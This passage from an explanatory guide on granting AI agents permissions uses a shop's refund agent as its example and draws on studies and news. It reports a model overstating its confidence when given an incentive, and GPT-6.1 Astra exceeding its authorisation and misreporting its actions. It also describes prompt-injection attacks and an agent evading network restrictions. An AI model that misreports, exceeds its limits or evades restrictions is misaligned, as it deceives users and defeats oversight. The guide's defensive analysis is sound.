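The shop can test directly whether the agent resists planted instructions, but an attacker who tries enough of them may still find one that works. If the agent resists 299 different planted instructions, the shop can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such instructions would work. If the rate is 1%, an attacker who tries 300 new ones has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse that wording, and later attacks may succeed almost every time.

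Testers should therefore behave like attackers, studying each refusal and adapting the next attempt. This finds more weaknesses than a fixed list of attacks does, but only those the testers are clever or patient enough to find. Even a long series of failed attacks doesn't justify giving the agent access that would be disastrous if an attacker gained control of it.

### When the agent reports its own confidence

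If the agent could say which refunds it was unsure about, there would be much less to check. But besides being overconfident, an agent may have a reason to exaggerate its confidence. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this with a user who either does a task herself or pays an agent to do it. The agent knows whether it will probably succeed, and it reports high or low confidence. It earns its fee whenever the user delegates, even if it fails.

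If success is worth $r$ to the user, doing the task herself costs her $e$, and the agent's fee is $c$, she should delegate when the chance of success is above

$$\rho^* = 1 - \frac{e-c}{r}$$

If a task is worth €10 to a user, and she can either do it herself with €4 worth of effort or pay an agent a €1 fee, delegating is the better choice only when the agent's chance of success is above 70%. She needs an honest report to know whether a task meets that threshold.

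Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting isn't stable in a two-round game. If the user assumed that every agent was honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. An agent could then bluff without damaging its reputation, so it would have no reason to stay honest. The user also can't see how the agent performs unless she delegates the task to it. An agent that expects to fail can sometimes protect its reputation by reporting low confidence so that she doesn't delegate.

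They then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so that a false report couldn't be an honest misjudgement. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It almost never reported low confidence when its chance of success was good.

In another experiment, the model answered mathematics questions and judged its own chances of being right. When the researchers simply asked for its confidence, the average was 82%, against an accuracy of 73%. In the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy doubled from 9.6 to 19.2 percentage points. The model's confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, as the average difference between the two fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. When the model reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside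 it.

The shop's agent doesn't earn a fee, so it may not have this incentive. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could unintentionally create a similar one, but their experiments gave the model the incentive directly, so they don't test this. The results are good evidence that a model can misreport what it knows when it has an incentive to, and weaker evidence that a typical support agent does so.

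In either case, the shop can compare the agent's reports with its log. If refunds with a stated confidence of 90% are right only 74% of the time, the shop should read "90%" as 74%. It should also hand over some low-confidence refunds under supervision to learn how the agent does on them. Correcting the stated confidence can't recover information that the reports don't contain. Arghal and colleagues estimate that the model's reporting destroyed 68% of what a trusting user could have gained from delegating with honest reports. Even a user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports would still bear 71% of that loss.

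More generally, an agent that can tell when someone is judging it may behave differently when nobody is.

### After a change

Companies change their agents often, and each change raises the question of how much of the old record still counts. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool, skill or workflow, and retesting the parts that it affects. For the shop, this might mean:

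| Change | Evidence that survives | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Old messages and their correct outcomes; the old success rate only as a heavily discounted prior | Every task class, tool failures and planted instructions |
| New rule for lost parcels | The record for other classes, provisionally | Lost-parcel refunds, and a small sample of everything else |
| New data format in the refund tool | Evidence that the agent judges complaints correctly | Every class that uses the tool |
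| Lower cap on refunds | The record for refunds below the new cap | What the agent does when a refund exceeds the cap |
| Customers in a new country | The record for existing customers | A sample of messages from the new country |

It is hard to tell which parts a change affects, because a failure can come from a combination of parts that each seem to work. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no single part has obviously failed. The shop should therefore run some complete tasks after every change, including tasks from classes it doesn't expect the change to affect.

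Old messages usually outlast the old success rate, because the correct decision on a broken vase doesn't depend on which model makes it. The shop can replay the messages through the old and the new configuration and look at the cases where only one of them is right. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend McNemar's test for such comparisons:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|n_{01} - n_{10}| - 1)^2}{n_{01} + n_{10}}$$

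The two counts are the refunds that only the new configuration gets right and those that only the old one gets right. If the new configuration corrects nine old errors and introduces one, the result is 4.9, which is above 3.84, the usual threshold for ruling out chance at the 5% level. If it corrects six and introduces four, the result is 0.1, and the shop has no good evidence of an improvement. The shop should still look at each new error, since one refund to the wrong customer may matter more than several corrected spelling mistakes.

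Replays have two weaknesses. First, a customer in an old log can't answer a question that only the new agent asks, so part of the retest has to use supervised live conversations. Second, if the shop keeps adjusting the instructions until the agent passes all the old messages, the agent may do well on those and no better on new ones. The shop can guard against this by setting aside some messages for testing only.

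An agent that learns from its own work is harder to requalify because its configuration keeps changing. Pan and colleagues would treat each update the agent keeps as a new version and retest it. If the shop's agent takes notes on how to handle complaints, the shop could hold the notes back, then test and release them together once a month.

Frequent updates therefore limit what any track record can show. A shop that has 100 refunds a month and changes its model monthly never has more than 100 refunds from one configuration. Even if all of them are correct, the upper limit on the failure rate stays at about 3%. To lower it to 1%, the shop would have to keep the same configuration for three months without an error, or justify counting results from earlier ones.

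## Combining permissions and track record in one decision

A track record limits how often an agent is likely to be wrong, and permissions limit how much one error can cost. Multiplying the two gives the shop a limit on its average loss per task, which it can compare with what it gains by delegating. If $p$ is the upper limit on the failure rate, $c$ is the most that one failure can cost and $b$ is the benefit of delegating one task, the shop should delegate when

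$$b > p \times c$$

The comparison applies only to permissions that the task needs, since any other permission adds to $c$ and nothing to $b$.

### What fifty refunds can justify

Suppose the agent has issued 50 refunds without an error, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. If the shop caps each refund at €100, its expected loss is at most €5.80 per refund. With the same record and a cap of €10,000, its expected loss could be as high as €580 per refund.

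If the agent saves ten minutes of staff time worth €4, neither cap passes the test. It is usually much quicker to tighten a permission than to build a longer track record. Lowering the cap to €50 immediately reduces the maximum expected loss to €2.90. To keep the €100 cap, the shop would have to show a failure rate below 4%, which takes 74 refunds without an error. To justify the €10,000 cap, it would need about 7,500 error-free refunds, which would take more than six years at 100 refunds a month.

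The shop can also use the rule to find the highest cap a record supports, $b/p$, which is about €69 after 50 flawless refunds and €400 after 299. The shop can therefore raise the cap as the record grows, as long as the agent handles large refunds about as well as small ones.

These figures are deliberately cautious. If the true failure rate is 2% and a typical wrong refund is €40, the average loss is only €0.80. Staff make mistakes too, so the shop should count only the losses that delegation adds. But it has to subtract the cost of checking the agent's work from the €4. The cap also doesn't limit what the shop loses when the agent rejects a valid claim and the customer never comes back.

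### When the failure rate no longer applies

The 5.8% limit applies to honest customers like the first fifty. Once an attacker has a planted instruction that works, the agent may fail on close to 100% of the messages containing it. The cap still holds as long as software outside the agent enforces it.

A cap on single refunds isn't enough against an attacker, because 500 refunds of €100 come to €50,000, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. With a limit of €1,000 a day, an attack can cost €1,000 if staff check the refunds every day, and €7,000 if nobody looks for a week. When it plans for attacks, the shop should ignore the failure rate and ask whether it could afford to lose the full amount.

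Limits on the number or size of the agent's actions can't cap the harm from some of them, such as sending a customer's address to a violent ex-partner, publishing a confidential file, or deleting the only copy of an account. The shop can't put a sensible number on $c$ in these cases, so the multiplication doesn't help.

Sometimes the shop can change the operation so that the harm has a limit. If the deletion tool only deactivates an account, and other software erases it 30 days later, a wrongful deletion is an inconvenience to a customer who notices in time. The shop can't take back an address once the agent has disclosed it, which is one more reason for the look-up tool to withhold it. If the agent can't do the task without risking unlimited harm, a person should make the decision.

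### AWS's graduated autonomy

A company can also let software adjust an agent's permissions as the agent's record changes. In August 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, published a design for this in *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*. The software scores the agent from 0 to 100 based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25% of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. Safety includes keeping to permitted tools, consistency means using tools in a predictable pattern, and compliance covers following guardrails and reasoning before acting.

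The score determines which of four tiers the agent belongs to:

| Tier | Score | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list, with only two tools visible |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Use everything, with checks only afterwards |

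Every new agent starts in T1, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score at least 5 points above the bottom of the next tier's range for the whole window. T3's range starts at 71, so an agent needs a score of 76 to enter T3 but stays there until its score falls to 71. This gap prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

Demotion is immediate if the agent's safety score drops below a separate floor or the software detects a prompt injection. Without the floor, an agent could make up for dangerous actions by being accurate and quick. Staff can also lower the safety score by rejecting the agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30% of them, the score can't exceed 70.

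Software between the agent and its tools checks every call against the agent's current permission tier, so the limits don't depend on the model's behaviour. If one agent delegates to another, the lower of their tiers applies. Any change to the agent's instructions, settings or tools triggers new tests, and a single unauthorised tool call in an adversarial test blocks the release.

The rules for demotion and enforcement are sensible. The promotion rules are weaker because a single score covers all of an agent's actions. Suppose 90 of every 100 actions are look-ups, 9 are refunds and 1 is a deletion. An agent that gets 30% of the refunds wrong and everything else right is 97.3% accurate overall. If it gets perfect scores on the other four dimensions, its total is about 99.3 and it qualifies for T4.

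Deletions barely affect the score. About 60% of windows would contain none, so the agent could reach T4 without having deleted an account. A wrongful deletion would lower the score by half a point through accuracy and would drop out of the calculation 50 actions later, which takes a day or two at 1,100 messages a month. The score would fall further if the safety dimension also registered the mistake, but the software might classify a deletion with a permitted tool as safe.

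T4 also conflicts with least privilege, because an agent with a high score still doesn't need the deletion tool to issue a refund. The shop should use the tier to decide how closely to supervise the agent within the minimum permission set, and leave everything outside that set disconnected.

### A separate score for each class

The shop could fix the main problem by calculating a separate score for each task class, so that only refunds count towards permission to issue refunds. As found earlier, success in one class can be a poor guide to success in another. Separate scores would take longer to build up. At 100 refunds a month, the shop would need two weeks to fill a window of 50. At ten deletions a month, it would need five months, and it would have to start again if it changed the agent's model in the meantime.

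Many shops would therefore never record enough deletions to let the agent do them alone, which is probably right for a rare and irreversible task. A single score for all actions would let the agent delete alone sooner, but only by counting look-ups as evidence about deletions.

Separate scores wouldn't be enough unless the weights also changed. Accuracy is a quarter of the total, so an agent that gets 30% of refunds wrong would lose only 7.5 points on its refund score. If it were perfect on everything else, it would score 92.5, which is too low to enter T4 but high enough to stay there. AWS lets companies change the weights and thresholds, so the shop could set a minimum for accuracy in each class, as AWS does for safety.

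After 50 refunds without a failure, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence. That record may justify a €50 cap, but not removing the cap.

### Other ways to link authority to a record

Tomašev and colleagues propose graduated authority, in which an agent that is trusted little works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while an agent with a strong reputation works with minimal intervention. This fits the refund rule better than AWS's tiers do, because a cap can rise gradually, while a tier unlocks whole kinds of action at once.

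The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sorts AI agents into four levels named after jobs. An Intern can only read and report. A Junior recommends actions and carries them out after a person approves, while a Senior acts alone and notifies people afterwards. A Principal works autonomously within one domain. The framework lists automated refunds "within limits" as an example of a Senior's work, and calls for limits on both single actions and their cumulative effect. The alliance, an industry body for cloud security, announced in April 2026 that it had acquired the framework, according to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026).

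Promotion to Senior requires at least four weeks as a Junior and more than 95% accuracy. Promotion to Principal requires another eight weeks and more than 99% accuracy. Both also require security tests, no critical incidents and approval from several people. But an agent may handle few tasks in that time. If it handled 20 refunds in eight weeks, all correctly, its measured accuracy would be 100%, while its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. It would need to handle 299 refunds without an error to support a claim of 99% accuracy.

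*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) sets the minimum at 20 sessions, which has the same problem. The document is an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards but hasn't adopted this draft as one. Sato gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, all starting at 0.5. They measure whether the agent's confidence is justified, whether it asks for help at the right times, whether it reaches its goals, how rarely it has to reverse its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal.

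Sato's proposal usefully makes scores fade when the agent is idle. With a half-life of 30 days, a score of 0.9 falls to 0.7 after a month without new evidence. This is reasonable because the work may have changed in the meantime. Sato combines all types of task in the scores, but elsewhere in the draft advises keeping a separate record for each type.

The scores can miss wrong decisions, though. Sato compares an agent's confidence with whether the rules allowed its action, so an agent that confidently issues wrong refunds within its permissions scores well. An agent that never reverses its mistakes also gets a perfect score for avoiding reversals. A shop using these scores would still need someone to judge whether each refund was correct.

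The proposals also differ on who can change an agent's authority. Sato always requires a person to approve an increase. Under Sato's proposal, a company may let software make mild reductions, but a person has to approve more urgent ones. Requiring approval for urgent reductions seems backwards, since an agent can do a lot of damage while its owner is asleep. Tomašev and colleagues would immediately cancel an agent's credentials, and those it has passed to other agents, when its reputation drops suddenly or its behaviour looks suspicious. It is probably best to reduce authority automatically, as both AWS and Tomašev and colleagues propose, and require human approval to increase it.

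*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The five levels depend on the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch and switch the agent off. A certificate would cover one combination of model, instructions, tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. This fits the idea that a track record applies to a particular configuration. But a certificate for a supplier's standard support agent wouldn't cover the version with the shop's three tools. The certificate would also limit how independently the agent works rather than what it can access.

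None of these proposals reports evidence that it reduces harm. AWS gives no results from companies that use its design, and Sato's worked example uses illustrative numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance describes one unnamed healthcare IT team whose staff approved more than 95% of an agent's recommendations without changes, but that figure doesn't measure harm, and there was no comparison group. Bengio and colleagues found that the evidence behind current practices for managing agents varies considerably in maturity.

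A fair test would compare tiers with a fixed minimum permission set rather than with unlimited access, which is riskier than either. A company with many similar shops could randomly assign each shop to one of the two, then compare the groups' losses and how many tasks their agents completed. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for tiers depends on the reasoning behind them.

### How to build a first record

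An agent that can't issue refunds can't build a record of issuing them. AWS's T1 and the alliance's Intern level don't solve this, because agents at those levels can only read. An agent's first promotion is therefore based on its record of reading, even though the promotion lets it write. The shop can collect better evidence in four ways, but each leaves a gap.

Simulation is the cheapest way to test the agent. The shop connects it to a copy of its systems, replays old complaints and makes tools fail on purpose. It can run hundreds of refunds, including some with planted instructions, without risking any money. But the simulated customers may be more cooperative than real ones, and the agent may behave better if it recognises a test. AWS therefore uses tests to block a bad version, but doesn't let good test results move a new agent out of T1.

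The shop can also have the agent draft decisions on live messages while staff issue the refunds, which shows how the agent handles real complaints. However, a draft can influence the person who reads it, so staff should decide a sample of cases before they see the agent's answer. Drafts also don't show what the agent does when the refund tool fails, which is when agents in ToolPrivBench most often turned to needlessly powerful tools.

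In the next arrangement, the agent has the refund tool, but a person must approve each use. The log now includes real tool calls and errors. But the approver may let mistakes through, and the log will then record them as successes. The shop also learns little about what the agent would do if nobody were watching.

Finally, the shop can let the agent issue refunds alone up to a small cap. With a limit of €20, a trial of 50 refunds can cost at most €1,000, and only €100 on average if the agent gets 10% of them wrong. This is the only one of the four options that shows how the agent performs unsupervised with real money, but it doesn't show how the agent would handle a €2,000 refund. A year without an attack is also weak evidence that a higher cap would be safe, because a €20 refund is hardly worth an attacker's effort and a larger one is more attractive.

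The shop can use all four in this order. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests a trial to find out how much help the agent needs. The tester first runs the tasks without human involvement, then adds a little more in each round until the agent reaches the required success rate. If the agent gets 98% of refunds right when a person answers its questions but only 80% alone, the shop knows to keep a person available to answer them.

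### Habitual approval

Human approval protects the shop only if people read what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests, compared with the 93% it reported earlier.

The company also ran an experiment to find out how many dangerous requests get through. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only 143 of them (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

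Anthropic's automatic check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that auto mode had allowed, so adding their review would have raised the number stopped only from 937 to 943. The remaining 110 dangerous commands would have got past both, so even a good automatic check doesn't replace a cap.

Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, and the testers might have paid more attention if they had been working on their own projects. Even so, the gap is large enough to make it hard to rely on approval alone. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

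Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue." It can also lead people to widen an agent's permissions. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Habitual approval can also inflate a track record. The Cloud Security Alliance lets a Junior agent become a Senior only if staff accept more than 95% of its recommendations. Suppose the agent gets 20% of refunds wrong and staff catch 13.6% of the errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands. Staff would accept 97.3% of its recommendations, and the agent would pass. It would fail only if it got more than a third of refunds wrong. AWS's cap on the safety score has the same weakness, because the score stays high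 when staff rarely reject anything.

The shop can measure the problem by occasionally putting an incorrect refund in the approval queue on purpose, with software blocking the payment. If staff catch only half of these, the acceptance rate is weak evidence of the agent's reliability. Tomašev and colleagues would require a written justification when a case is uncertain, and they warn against keeping a person in the process just to take the blame.

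Users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Some of that gap surely reflects taste, since a user can dislike a safe plan. But the gap suggests that the shop should show staff the complaint, the evidence and the proposed refund together, rather than ask them to approve each tool call.

### A more capable model that OpenAI held back

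In September 2026, OpenAI had to weigh a new model's better performance against its worse record of staying within limits. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company had cancelled the model's planned October release. OpenAI had meant to use it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, for complex tasks with less human help.

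In internal tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks. But it sometimes exceeded its permissions without asking, and it didn't always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

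Jain described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and getting it to push through obstacles. When a tool fails, a persistent agent keeps looking for other ways to finish the task, including some the user never authorised. A test that counts only finished tasks would reward that behaviour. OpenAI hasn't said how often the model did this, so nobody outside the company can judge how far it fell short.

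Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that a different model was involved in a separate incident on 20 September, when an agent got around network restrictions during training. The decision to pause GPT-6.1 Astra's release therefore rested on that model's own test results. At the end of September, OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep working on the underlying model.

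A shop with tight permissions might have used the model safely for refunds, because its software would have blocked any attempt to exceed those permissions. OpenAI couldn't assume that all its customers had set tight permissions, since many of them give a coding agent access to almost everything on their computers. Tight permissions also wouldn't have made the model's reports accurate, so the shop would have had to take its record of refunds from the payments system instead of the agent's own account.
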